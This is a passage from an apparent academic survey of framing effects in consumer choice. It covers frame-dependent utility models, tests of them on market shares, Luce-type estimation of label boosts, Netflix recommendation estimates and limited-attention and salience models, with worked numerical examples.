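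In a numerical illustration of one of Salant and Siegel's examples, a streaming service costs nothing to provide and has 100 potential customers. The full catalogue is worth 6 to some and 10 to the rest, and part of it is worth a proportional amount. The frame adds 2 to the apparent value of the full catalogue. If 20 customers have the lower value, the seller without the frame charges 10 and serves only the other 80, for a total surplus of 800. With the frame, the seller also sells a third of the catalogue for 2, which raises the total to 840. If 45 customers have the lower value, the seller without the frame sells the full catalogue to everyone for 6, for a total surplus of 820. With the frame, the seller charges 10 for the full catalogue and 2 for a third of it, which lowers the total to 640. In both cases, the seller takes the whole surplus when using the frame.

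Salant and Siegel prove more generally that framing raises total surplus when a small enough share of buyers has a low willingness to pay. They assume that buyers with a high willingness to pay gain more from any improvement in the product, with or without a frame, and that the frame is not too strong. A very strong frame can reduce the seller's profit by leading buyers with a low willingness to pay to choose the premium version, return it and leave. If these buyers learned to resist the frame and came back for the basic version, the seller would no longer have to make that version so attractive. Buyers can therefore be worse off when they are more sophisticated.

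Salant and Siegel also study an insurer that highlights one policy. Customers who consider a policy with less cover than the highlighted one expect to regret it if they have an accident. In the most profitable contract, the insurer always sells some cover to low-risk customers, while high-risk customers either buy more cover than their possible loss or buy none.

This kind of highlighting lowers the value of the other policies, so it doesn't fit Cheung and Masatlioglu's model. Suppose the basic, middle and premium policies are worth 10, 9 and 2 to a customer. If the insurer highlights the premium policy, anticipated regret might lower the value of the basic policy by 3.5 and the middle one by 2. The values become 6.5, 7 and 2, so she switches from the basic policy to the middle one. She didn't choose the premium policy, but removing its highlight would make her switch back, which violates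 IIFA.

### When a label carries information

One objection is that a shopper may have good reason to value a labelled product more. Suppose b is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6 to her, while a is worth 5 for certain. If she knows that the shop labels b "recommended" only when it is worth 6, she should take b when it has the label and a when it doesn't. A model with frame-dependent utility fits these choices with u(b) = 2 and v(b) = 4, but the label has changed only what she believes about b.

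The objection also applies to rewording. Speakers often choose their wording according to how something compares with what is normal, and listeners can infer that comparison. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Participants read about a basketball player's record in terms of either shots made or shots missed, then estimated how an average player performs. Those who read about shots made gave a lower average. A second group received these estimates and rated a player described in neutral terms. They rated the player more highly when the estimates came from people who had read about shots made. The inferences were therefore enough to reproduce the effect, though this does not show that they cause all of it in ordinary settings. A second experiment suggested that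 blocking the inferences may also block the effect.

Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, build a model in which frames affect only information. People are unsure what the options will give them, and the frame affects what they learn before choosing. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise a utility function that is the same in every frame. On this account, splitting the colours in the roulette experiment made it easier to see that B was better, without making B more valuable. Caplin and Martin also cite a health insurance experiment by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor. When deductibles were described in plain language, the share of people choosing a plan that was worse than another in every case fell from 48% to 18%.

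Plain wording isn't always better in this model. In Caplin and Martin's hypothetical example, employees choose between a cheap plan and a premium plan, which offers better access to doctors about half the time. With ordinary wording, 80% choose the cheap plan when access is the same, and 20% choose the cheap plan when the premium plan's access is better. With plain wording, those shares rise to 90% and 70%. A modeller who assumed frame-dependent utility could say that plain wording raises the cheap plan's utility.

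Caplin and Martin instead ask which wording makes people's choices depend more closely on access to doctors. If a random 63% of the people who chose the premium plan under ordinary wording switched plans, and a random 3% of those who chose the cheap plan did too, the shares would match those under plain wording. No such random switching could turn the plain-wording shares into the ordinary-wording ones. Choices under ordinary wording therefore contain more information about access to doctors, and Caplin and Martin prove that people are at least as well off with that wording under every utility function that fits the data.

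Whether a label provides information matters for welfare even when it doesn't change what people choose. In the first example, if the boost is only a framing effect, a shopper who takes the labelled b gives up an option worth 5 for one worth 4. If she learns from the label that b is worth 6, she gains 1 by choosing b.

Salant and Rubinstein can reply that an informative label is not a frame by their definition. That definition fits music in a shop, or a coloured box around a product chosen at random. It fits endorsements such as "Amazon's Choice" less well, because a shopper can reasonably suppose that Amazon did not pick the product at random. Cheung and Masatlioglu apply their model mainly to endorsements and describe them as cues that consumers may interpret as relevant to their preferences. They also note that the same equations can describe a real improvement, such as same-day delivery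 or a 15% discount.

We can't tell from IIFA which interpretation is right, because it holds whenever each mark raises the value of its own option and doesn't affect the others, whatever the reason. Some informative labels violate it. For example, a "best-seller" label on c might make a shopper doubt that a is as popular as she thought and switch from a to b. Choices that satisfy IIFA are therefore good evidence that each mark affects only its own option and never lowers its value, but they don't show that marks mislead anyone. Marks could instead work by drawing attention.

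Caplin and Martin's model doesn't fully cover endorsements either, because they assume that people start with the same beliefs in every frame. This excludes cases where a policymaker's choice of frame signals that one option is better. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) allows for such cases by letting the listener's initial belief depend on the wording.

Experimenters can separate information from other effects by controlling how informative a frame is. Caplin and Martin (2014), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, distinguished the effect of a list's layout from the effect of how likely the first item is to be the best. Their experiments confirmed that information about this likelihood affects choices. To test endorsement labels, a shop could assign them at random and tell shoppers that it had done so. If the labels still increased sales, information about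 quality could not be the reason, and u would be a better guide than u + v to what shoppers want.

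## Can frame-dependent utility be tested on market shares?

A shop can test IIFA on one customer by removing the mark from a product she did not choose and checking whether she makes the same choice again. Sales figures contain less information. They may show that 20% of buyers chose a certain camera in April and 30% chose it in May, when it had a "recommended" banner, but the buyers in the two months were mostly different people.

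Shares can also hide what individuals do, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a café sells equal amounts of tea and coffee whether it marks tea, coffee, both or neither. Half of its customers might always drink tea and half always coffee, but the sales would be the same if half followed the marks and half avoided them. When the café marks only one drink, the followers take it and the avoiders take the other. When it marks both or neither, the followers take tea and the avoiders take coffee. The avoiders violate IIFA, since they take tea only when coffee alone has a mark. The café can therefore learn from its sales only whether some population of customers who maximise a frame-dependent utility could have produced them, not whether all its customers do so.

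Cheung and Masatlioglu make this question precise with their *frame-dependent random utility model*. Let ρ(x, F) be the share of shoppers who choose x when the shop marks the options in F. A *type* is a deterministic choice rule that satisfies IIFA. The model holds if, for one fixed mixture of types, ρ(x, F) equals the total share of the types that choose x in F, for every option x and every frame F.

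There are 6 types with two options, 33 with three and 196 with four. Ordinary random utility has only 2, 6 and 24, one for each ranking. To count the types, start with every option marked, remove the mark from whatever the shopper chooses, and repeat until she chooses an unmarked option. The order in which the options lost their marks and her final choice determine what she chooses in every other frame. If i of the n options lose their marks, there are n!/(n − i)! possible orders, and her final choice can be any of those i options. With three options, this gives 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 33.

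### Sums that cannot be negative

Even six options give 9,786 types, so it is hard to search directly for a suitable mixture of them. Cheung and Masatlioglu instead adapt a test that Block and Marschak devised for ordinary random utility around 1960. The adapted test adds and subtracts the shares of one option across different frames.

For an option a that has no mark in frame F, the sum is

y(a, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| ρ(a, B), over all frames B that contain F but not a.

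In words, take a's share when the shop marks F. Subtract its share in each frame that marks one more rival, add its share in each frame that marks two more, and keep alternating until every rival has a mark. For an option a that does have a mark in F, the sum follows the same pattern:

q(a, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| ρ(a, B), over all frames B that contain F.

Under the model, each sum is the share of shoppers who behave in a particular way. The shoppers in y(a, F) choose unmarked a when the shop marks F, but would stop choosing it if the shop also marked any one of the other unmarked options. The shoppers in q(a, F) do the same when a is marked. A share of shoppers can't be negative, so the model requires every sum to be at least zero.

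By *Theorem 2*, this is also sufficient if the observer has the shares for every frame, so some mixture of types fits them if and only if no q and no y is negative. With three options there are 24 sums to check, one for each option in each of the eight frames. In ordinary random utility, nobody chooses an option outside the menu, so the q sums are enough, as Falmagne proved in 1978. People do choose unmarked options, so the shares of frame-dependent maximisers have to satisfy the conditions on y as well.

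Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example that looks consistent with the model. Option a has 70% of the market when nothing is marked, 45% when the shop marks either b or c, and 10% when it marks both. Marks on its rivals hurt a, and more marks hurt it more. But

y(a, ∅) = 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.1 = −0.1,

so no population of frame-dependent maximisers could produce these shares.

Of 100 shoppers, 70 take a when the shop marks nothing. Of those 70, 25 leave a when the shop marks only b, and 25 leave when it marks only c. In the model, anyone who leaves a when the shop marks both goes to b or c, and would also have gone there if that were the only marked option. At most 50 shoppers should therefore leave when the shop marks both, but 60 do. These four shares refute the model however many other products the shop sells.

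In the model, each mark can therefore take customers from a, but two marks together can't take more than the sum of what each takes alone. The first three shares were enough to predict that a would keep between 20% and 45% of the market when both rivals had marks.

q can also be negative when a has a mark. Suppose a's share is 80% when the shop marks only a, 65% when it also marks either b or c, and 40% when it marks all three. Then q(a, {a}) = 0.8 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.4 = −0.1. Now suppose the shares come from menus instead of frames, so that 65% of people choose a from {a, b} and from {a, c}, and 40% choose it from {a, b, c}. Everybody chooses a when it is the only option, so the sum is 1 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.4 = 0.1, and ordinary random utility could explain the same figures.

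Real shares come from samples, and each sum combines the sampling errors of several shares. If a shop observed 100 different shoppers in each of the four frames in the first example, the standard error of y(a, ∅) would be about 9 percentage points, so a result of −10 points would be weak evidence. With 1,000 shoppers per frame, the standard error would be about 3 points.

Statisticians have mostly worked on this problem for ordinary random utility. A common method is to find the probabilities closest to the data that fit the theory, then test whether chance could explain the remaining distance. This can be slow because the calculation must be repeated on many resampled versions of the data. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, speed it up by working with the Block–Marschak sums, or with an equivalent network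 of flows, instead of listing every ranking. They treat the probabilities for unobserved menus as unknowns. On a dataset with 25 options, their method reduced the computing time from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. Tests on random subsets of 12 options and a default usually gave weaker evidence against random utility than the test on the full set. Cheung and Masatlioglu's model has a similar network, so the same approach should work for frames.

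### Following shoppers through the frames

The network also shows how much an observer can learn about the types. It has one node for each frame, from the frame with every option marked at the top to the frame with none marked at the bottom. All shoppers start at the top. When a shopper chooses a marked option, it loses its mark and she moves down to the resulting frame. When she chooses an unmarked option, she leaves the network. The share of shoppers who reach frame F and choose marked a is q(a, F), and the share who reach F and leave with unmarked a is y(a, F). Every shopper who reaches a frame either moves down or leaves, so the flow into each frame equals the flow out.

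Each route from the top to an exit represents a type. If no flow is negative, the observer can divide the flows into routes and construct a population that fits the shares. Cheung and Masatlioglu use this construction to prove that their conditions are sufficient.

They illustrate the method with two options and these shares:

| | Both marked | Only a marked | Only b marked | Neither marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
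| Share of a | λ = 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | γ = 0.6 |
| Share of b | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The model fits for any λ and γ between 0.1 and 0.7. With the values in the table, 40 out of 100 shoppers choose a and 60 choose b when both options are marked.

The 40 shoppers who first chose option a move to the frame where only b has a mark. Only 10 of all 100 shoppers would choose a in that frame, and all 10 must be among these 40, since anyone who takes unmarked a over marked b also takes a when both have marks. These 10 leave the network with a, and the other 30 switch to b. The 60 who first chose b move to the frame where only a has a mark. There, 30 leave with unmarked b and 30 switch to a.

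In the frame with no marks, 50 of the 60 people who switched, 30 from each group, choose a and 10 choose b. We can't tell from the shares which group the 10 came from. If all 10 first chose a, the mixture is the first one below, and if all 10 first chose b, it is the second.

| Both marked | Only a marked | Only b marked | Neither marked | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
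| a | a | a | a | 10% | 10% |
| b | b | b | b | 30% | 30% |
| a | a | b | a | 20% | 30% |
| b | a | b | a | 30% | 20% |
| a | a | b | b | 10% | 0% |
| b | a | b | b | 0% | 10% |

Any mixture in between fits too. The observer can be sure that marks never affect 40% of shoppers, and that the other 60% take the marked option whenever only one is marked. But he can't tell how many shoppers change their choice when the shop goes from marking neither option to marking both. These shoppers are the fourth and fifth types, who make up 40% of all shoppers in the first mixture and 20% in the second.

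To get a single answer, Cheung and Masatlioglu use a rule that the economist Elchin Suleymanov proposed for ordinary random utility. It assumes that what shoppers choose in a frame doesn't depend on the route they took to it. Since 50 of the 60 shoppers in the last frame choose a, the rule assigns 25 of those 50 to each group, halfway between the two mixtures. Any shares that fit the model have exactly one mixture of this kind. But the data give no reason to believe that shoppers are independent in this way, so the rule is a convention for choosing among equally good explanations.

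### Measuring the boost

Types record only which option wins in each frame, so even a unique mixture would not reveal the size of anyone's boost. Cheung and Masatlioglu get a number by adding marks to Luce's rule. In their *F-Luce* model, each option has a weight u(x) > 0 and a boost v(x) ≥ 0. The share of a marked option is

ρ(x, F) = (u(x) + v(x)) / (u(X) + v(F)),

where u(X) is the sum of all the weights and v(F) is the sum of the boosts of the marked options. The share of an unmarked option has the same denominator but only u(x) on top.

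Suppose a, b and c have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and c has a boost of 2. With nothing marked, their shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. If the shop marks c, the total weight rises to 8 and the shares become 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8.

An observer who sees only the shares can reverse this calculation. He takes the shares with nothing marked as the weights, so u(c) = 1/6, while a and b together have 5/6. When the shop marks c, it gets 3/8 of the market and the others get 5/8. Their weights haven't changed, so c's weight with the mark must be (3/8) ÷ (5/8) × 5/6 = 1/2. The boost is therefore 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, which is twice c's weight, as it should be. Multiplying everything by 6 gives back the original 3, 2, 1 and 2. In general,

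v(x) = ρ(x, {x}) × (1 − ρ(x, ∅)) / (1 − ρ(x, {x})) − ρ(x, ∅).

Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that u and v are unique up to a common scale. To recover them, the observer needs to see the shares when nothing is marked, and to see each option marked in at least one frame where some other option is unmarked. The unmarked option's weight is already known, so the observer can measure the marked options' weights against it. With four options, it is enough to see the shares with nothing marked, with two options marked, and with the other two marked.

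Two axioms characterise the model:

- *Strong Luce-IIA*: if neither x nor y gains or loses a mark between two frames, the ratio of their shares is the same in both.
- *F-Regularity*: if the shop removes the mark from one option, the share of any option that was already unmarked does not fall.

The first axiom covers two marked options, two unmarked options, or one of each. It ensures that a marked option's measured weight is the same whichever unmarked option it is compared with. The axiom would still hold if a label put people off and so reduced an option's weight. F-Regularity excludes that case, because removing an off-putting label from one product would reduce the shares of the unmarked ones.

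By *Theorem 3*, when there are at least three options and every share is positive, shares observed in all frames with up to two marks fit F-Luce if and only if they satisfy both axioms. With only two options, Strong Luce-IIA doesn't restrict the shares, because changing the frame always changes the status of at least one option. The test then needs another condition. The odds of a over b when both have marks, multiplied by the odds when neither does, must equal the odds when only a has a mark multiplied by the odds when only b does. In the two-option example, the first product is (2/3) × (3/2) = 1 and the second is (7/3) × (1/9) ≈ 0.26, so the shares fit a mixture of types but not F-Luce. Shares that fit F-Luce always fit a mixture of types, since every F-Luce rule is also a frame-dependent random utility rule.

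Marking one option at a time and comparing the boosts would show whether a mark adds the same amount to every option or adds more to the options that people already like. Marking only c would not show this because, in the example, a boost of 2 for any marked option then gives the same shares as a boost of twice the option's weight. The shares differ when the shop marks everything.

| | Nothing marked (a, b, c) | Only c marked | Everything marked |
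|---|---|---|---|
| Every boost is 2 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| Every boost is twice the weight | 50%, 33%, 17% | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 50%, 33%, 17% |

Marking every option narrows the gaps between them if the boosts are equal, but has no effect if the boosts are proportional. Cheung's *Essays on Consumer Choice and Social Preference* (2022) uses an earlier version of the model in which a recommendation multiplies an option's weight by a factor of at least 1. The factor can differ between options, so the two versions are equivalent. For example, a boost of 2 and a factor of 3 both raise a weight of 1 to 3.

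### What the Luce form rules out

In F-Luce, a marked option takes customers from all the unmarked options in proportion to their shares. When the shop marks c in the example, a loses 12.5 points and b loses about 8.3, which matches the 3 to 2 ratio of their weights. This is hard to believe when some products are closer substitutes than others.

Suppose a wine shop sells one white and two reds. With nothing marked, 40% of customers buy the white, 40% the first red and 20% the second red. When the shop marks the second red, half of those who bought the first red switch to it and nobody else changes, so the shares become 40%, 20% and 40%. All these customers could be frame-dependent maximisers, but the ratio of the white's share to the first red's has risen from 1 to 2 although neither was marked, which violates Strong Luce-IIA. If the shop fitted F-Luce to the shares with nothing marked and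 to the second red's new share, it would estimate the white's new share at 30% instead of 40%. Its estimate of the boost from marking would also be unreliable, because F-Luce assumes that all unmarked options lose customers at the same rate.

Cheung and Masatlioglu acknowledge that economists often consider Luce's rule too restrictive, and suggest looking for versions of F-Luce based on other models. One is nested logit, which groups similar options so that they compete more closely with each other. Another is the model that Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice*, which gives each option a salience parameter as well as a utility. More flexible models would have more parameters to estimate, and an observer might need more frames to recover the boosts.

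### When the shop decides who sees the mark

All these tests assume that the same mixture of people sees every frame. A physical shop can come close to this by changing its banners at random from week to week. Online shops often tailor recommendations to each customer, which violates the assumption. Suppose half of a site's customers always buy a, the other half always buy b, and the site recommends b only to people who have bought it before. Then b's share is 100% among customers who see the recommendation and zero among the others. Fitting F-Luce to these shares would give the recommendation a very large boost, even though it changed nobody's choice.

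*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) analyses the corresponding problem for menus. If the menu that people see depends on their preferences, a population of ordinary utility maximisers can produce any apparent anomaly. The paper proposes recording how often each menu appears as well as what people choose from it. These data limit the possible interpretations of the choices, and by comparing enough different markets, researchers can recover both the effect of the menu and the platform's rule for assigning it.

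Netflix has the data to account for selective recommendations because it knows what it showed each user. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated a model of two million American users choosing among about 7,000 titles. In their model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's utility, much like the boost v. To separate the bonus from users' tastes, they assumed that, after controlling for all the information the recommendation system had about a user, the remaining variation in its recommendations was as good as random. They then checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers substituted between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

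According to their estimates, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that he watches it. But this effect accounts for only 6.8% of the gap in viewing between a typical user who gets the recommendation and an average user who doesn't. Another 51.3% exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them, and 41.9% because the recommendation has a larger effect on those people than on others. A shop that compared customers who saw a mark with customers who didn't could therefore overestimate its effect on an average customer many times over.

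Zielnicki and colleagues assume that recommendations work through a utility bonus. Their experiment tests how well the model predicts substitution, not whether the bonus reflects a change in how much users value a title. They describe the bonus as shorthand for both the higher chance that users consider a recommended title and the information the recommendation gives about its quality. Their estimates would look the same if most users had never noticed the title before Netflix put it on the first screen.

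## What if a frame changes what people notice?

In models of limited attention, a person has a fixed ranking of the options but chooses only among those she notices, which form her *consideration set*. A frame can change her choice by changing this set, without changing how she ranks the options.

An observer who can't see the consideration set has to assume something about it. Otherwise, as *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out, he can explain any choice by saying that the person noticed only the option she took. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) proposed the mild assumption that removing an option the person did not notice leaves her consideration set unchanged. If Γ(S) is the consideration set when the menu is S, this means that Γ(S∖{a}) = Γ(S) whenever a is not in Γ(S). A Γ with this property is called an *attention filter*. Someone who reads only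 the first page of search results has an attention filter, because deleting a result from page three doesn't change page one.

If removing an option that a person hasn't noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged, her choices can reveal some of her preferences. Suppose she chooses x from a menu, but chooses something else once y is removed. She must have noticed y, because otherwise removing it would not have changed her choice. Since she noticed y and still chose x, she prefers x to y.

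Suppose a person in Salant and Rubinstein's (A, n) model looks at x first, then y, then z, likes them in the opposite order, and considers only the first two available. She chooses y from all three, but z when x is unavailable. An observer who doesn't know how many options she considers can therefore infer that she prefers y to x, but learns nothing about how she ranks z. She also chooses y from {x, y} and z from {x, z}. All these choices fit her true ranking, with z on top, but they also fit someone who likes z least and notices only z when it is offered with one other option.

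With three options, some attention filter can explain all 24 choice functions. Only removing an option from the full menu can reveal a preference, and that preference is always for the option chosen from the full menu, so the revealed preferences never conflict. With four options, they can conflict. If a person chooses x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}, she prefers x to y. If she also chooses y from {w, x, y} but w from {w, y}, she prefers y to x, so no attention filter can explain her choices.

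### Noticing by chance

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, let attention vary from one occasion to the next. The person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), independently of the others, and takes the best option she notices. If she notices none, she takes nothing. The probability that she chooses a is therefore

p(a, A) = γ(a) × (product of 1 − γ(b) over every b in A that she ranks above a).

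Suppose she ranks three cereals x, y, z from best to worst and notices them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Cereals on the shelf | x | y | z | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| Without x | – | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Without y | 50% | – | 20% | 30% |
| Without z | 50% | 40% | – | 10% |

Removing x doubles the shares of y and z, and removing y multiplies z's share by five. Removing z leaves the other two shares unchanged. Manzini and Mariotti prove that theirs is the only rule under which removing one option affects another in this one-directional way, and by the same factor in every menu. The observer can therefore recover the ranking from the direction of the effects and the attention probabilities from their size. Since removing x doubles the share of y, 1 − γ(x) must be 1/2. He can't infer the ranking from the shares alone, because if she noticed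 x only a quarter of the time, she would choose y 60% of the time and x 25%, despite preferring x.

Failing to notice an option has the same effect on choices as temporarily ranking it below taking nothing. Ryan (2026), in *Category-dependent preferences and stochastic choice*, uses this equivalence to show that a family of models including Manzini and Mariotti's is a special case of random utility. So their rule can't explain the camera experiment either, in which B lost customers when C was no longer on offer.

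Cattaneo and colleagues give up independence and keep only a condition they call *monotonic attention*, which requires that removing an option outside a set T never makes T less likely to be the consideration set. This condition allows the camera results. For example, when the shop offers all three cameras, 30% of people might notice only A, 68% B and C, and 2% only C. When it offers only A and B, 48% might notice only A and 52% only B. Everybody can then have the same ranking, as long as it puts B above C.

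The observer can infer only that B is better than C. If removing b reduces a's share, the person must sometimes have chosen a while also considering b, because the removal does not make any consideration set without b less likely. So the person prefers a to b. In this example the conclusion is expected, since C was the inferior camera.

### Attention that follows the frame

In these models attention belongs to the options. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Sonal (2021), in *Frame-based stochastic choice rule*, attach it to the frame. Each option appears with a frame, such as a type of packaging or an advertisement, and each frame f draws attention with probability γ(f). A person chooses x if the frame of x draws her attention and the frames of the options that beat x do not. If a better option has the same frame as x, she never chooses x. Otherwise,

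p(x) = γ(frame of x) × (product of 1 − γ(f) over the frames f of the options that beat x).

Suppose x is better than y, and a person notices a plainly presented option with probability 0.5 and a marked one with probability 0.8. The last column of the table shows the share y would have if the person noticed each option independently, as in Manzini and Mariotti's rule.

| | x | y | Nothing | y with independent attention |
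|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Only y marked | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Only x marked | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both marked | 80% | 0% | 20% | 16% |

In the second row, y gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and in the third it gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The person prefers x throughout and buys it whenever she notices it, so marking y takes no customers from x. The 40% who buy y would otherwise have bought nothing.

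When x is marked, y sells better unmarked. If y were marked too, everyone who noticed y would also notice x, which is better. The shop also sells more in total by marking one product (90%) than by marking both (80%). These predictions are plausible when the frame is a place, such as a shelf or a catalogue page, because someone who looks there sees everything in it. They are less plausible for banners scattered over a web page, where a shopper may see one banner and miss another. A shop can test the predictions by marking both products and counting the sales of y.

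Choices from two kinds of presentation are enough to recover the whole rule. An option offered alone sells with the probability that its frame draws attention, and when two options share a frame, only the better one sells. The first prediction is demanding, since a delicious cereal and a dull one must sell equally well when each is offered alone in the same packaging. The rule doesn't allow for a shopper who notices the dull cereal and decides not to buy it.

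Bhattacharya and his co-authors require the ranking to be complete, so that one of any two options beats the other, but they do not require it to be transitive. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and each has its own frame with an attention probability of 0.5. Then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of people choose each option, and the remaining 25% take nothing. Half of these people notice nothing. The other half notice all three options, but each option loses to another, so they choose none of them. To interpret "took nothing" as "noticed nothing", a modeller therefore has to rule out such cycles, at least among options that a person might notice together.

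Some options may always get attention, such as a national brand or the brand that a customer bought last time. Bansal (2024), in *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives*, shows that an observer can identify these options without knowing them in advance. In one of his examples, he observes four menus of three options:

| Menu | a | b | c | d | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 40% | 30% | 30% | – | 0% |
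| {a, c, d} | 60% | – | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| {b, c, d} | – | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| {a, b, d} | 40% | 30% | – | 20% | 10% |

Everyone takes something when c is available, and nobody takes d. Bansal assumes that a person may notice any combination of the other options, so c must always get attention and must be better than d. People sometimes take a or b when c is available, so both are better than c. An observer can't tell from the data whether a or b is better, but could if he assumed that people notice the options other than c independently, as in Manzini and Mariotti's rule.

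### Attention to attributes

People can notice every option and still overlook something about each one. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) models a shopper who compares products on attributes such as a phone's screen and camera. She ranks the products separately on each attribute a, and attends to that attribute with a probability γ(a) greater than 1/2. If screen size is the only attribute, she chooses the phone with the best screen with probability γ(a), and otherwise chooses one of the others at random. With several attributes, the probability of choosing a phone is the product of its one-attribute probabilities.

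In one example, a shopper ranks three phones in the order x, y, z on the first attribute and y, x, z on the second, and the attention probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9.

| | x | y | z | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute only | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Second attribute only | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Both attributes | 3% | 18% | 1% | 78% |

The last row shows what we would see if she picked a phone separately for each attribute and bought one only when both picks agreed. Basu Mallik and colleagues interpret the 78% as people putting off a difficult choice.

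A seller can exploit this rule by choosing which attributes to show. Suppose the attention probabilities for attributes a, b and c are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, as in an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Attributes and Limited Attention* (2024). Phone x is better than phone y on a and c, and worse on b. If the seller shows a and b, 18% of shoppers buy x and 28% buy y. If he shows a and c, 54% buy x and 4% buy y. Choosing which attributes to show is closer to emphasis framing than to rewording, since the attributes contain real information. Basu Mallik and colleagues say that their attributes are not frames in Salant and Rubinstein's sense.

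The rule also implies that showing another attribute never increases any product's sales. A phone that is best on ten attributes, each noticed with probability 0.9, sells to only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of shoppers, even if it has no weaknesses. It's also odd that a shopper who ignores an attribute never buys the phone that is best on it, since she could pick it by chance.

Their second rule averages over the attributes instead of multiplying, and gives credit for second and third place. With three products, the first, second and third places on an attribute are worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the attention to it. In the example, x gets (0.6 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/3)/2 = 30%, y gets 32.5%, z gets 12.5%, and only 25% of shoppers buy nothing. A new product that is worse than x on everything can help x against y, by pushing y from second place to third on an attribute where x is first. The multiplying rule can't produce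 this attraction effect unless the attributes change, but the averaging rule can't produce the *compromise effect*, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. Under either rule, an observer can recover every ranking and attention probability, but this requires unusually detailed data, from sales with one attribute on show at a time.

In both rules the probability of attending to an attribute is fixed. In Ghaderi's *Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (2026), people instead tend to attend to attributes that make the choice easy. A person attends to some subset J of the attributes, then chooses by Luce's rule, with each option's weight equal to e raised to its total utility on those attributes. She attends to J with probability proportional to e^(−αH), where H is the entropy of her choice probabilities given J. Entropy measures indecision and is zero when she is sure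 to take one option and highest when all are equally likely.

Suppose flat A is worth 0 for its location and 9 for its size, flat B is worth 3 for its location and 6 for its size, and α = 2. She has a 95% chance of taking B if she considers only location, and a 95% chance of taking A if she considers only size. If she considers both, the flats tie. The entropy of her choice is 0.19 in the first two cases and 0.69 in the third, so she attends to location alone 42% of the time, to size alone 42%, and to both 15%. Overall, she takes each flat half the time.

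If we add a flat almost identical to A, worth 0.1 for its location and 8.9 for its size, considering size alone no longer settles the choice, because it leaves her undecided between A and its near-copy. She therefore attends to size alone only 26% of the time and to location alone 60% of the time, and B's share rises from 50% to 59%. No random utility rule allows this, because under random utility a new option can't raise the share of an existing one.

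Ghaderi is mainly interested in changes of menu, but also extends the model to attributes that take effort to process, which lets frames affect choice. Suppose the agent puts the flats' locations in small print, and this multiplies the weight on every subset that includes location by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. With the original two flats, A's share rises from 50% to 69%, although her tastes have not changed.

### What stands out

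In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's salience theory, attention changes how much an attribute counts. A consumer compares each attribute of a product with its average across the products she has in mind, and gives more weight to the attribute that differs proportionally more from its average. One common measure of this difference is |a − ā|/(a + ā), where a is the product's level of the attribute and ā is the average.

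Suppose one wine has a quality of 32 and costs 20, and another has a quality of 20 and costs 10. A consumer who weighted quality and price equally would value them at 12 and 10 and buy the first. The average quality is 26 and the average price is 15, so both wines are proportionally further from the average in price than in quality, which makes price more salient. If she gives quality a weight of 0.7, the wines are worth 0.7 × 32 − 20 = 2.4 and 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4, so she buys the cheaper one.

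The restaurant then leaves a sold-out bottle on the list, with a quality of 20 and a price of 30. She can order the same wines as before, but if she includes this bottle in her comparison, the average price rises to 20 and the average quality falls to 24. The first wine now has an average price and unusually high quality, so its quality stands out and she values it at 32 − 0.7 × 20 = 18. The cheap wine's price still stands out, so she values it at 4, as before, and buys the first wine. In later work, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer let the average come partly from memory, so a price may stand out because it is higher than the consumer remembers.

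Ghaderi points out that salience theory reweights tastes, whereas his own model keeps tastes fixed and changes which attributes a person uses. Salience theory therefore explains framing through attention, but its utilities depend on the frame. Salience can raise or lower the value of every option at once, unlike the boost in Cheung and Masatlioglu's model.

A consumer may also attend to only one category of options. In Ryan's model, she picks a category at random and takes the best available option in it. Her ranking within each category is consistent, but rankings in different categories may conflict. Suppose resort a offers swimming and museums, b offers swimming and hiking, and c offers hiking and museums. The swimming is better at b than at a, the hiking is better at c than at b, and the museums are better at a than at c. If she is equally likely to want each activity, she chooses b over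 a, c over b, and a over c, each two-thirds of the time.

When all three resorts are available, she chooses each a third of the time. If a travel site opened on its swimming page and so made her think only of swimming, she would choose resort b every time. An observer can work out from her choices how often she thinks of each category, but can infer her preference between two options only if she sometimes considers them together.

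### Making the same options harder to consider

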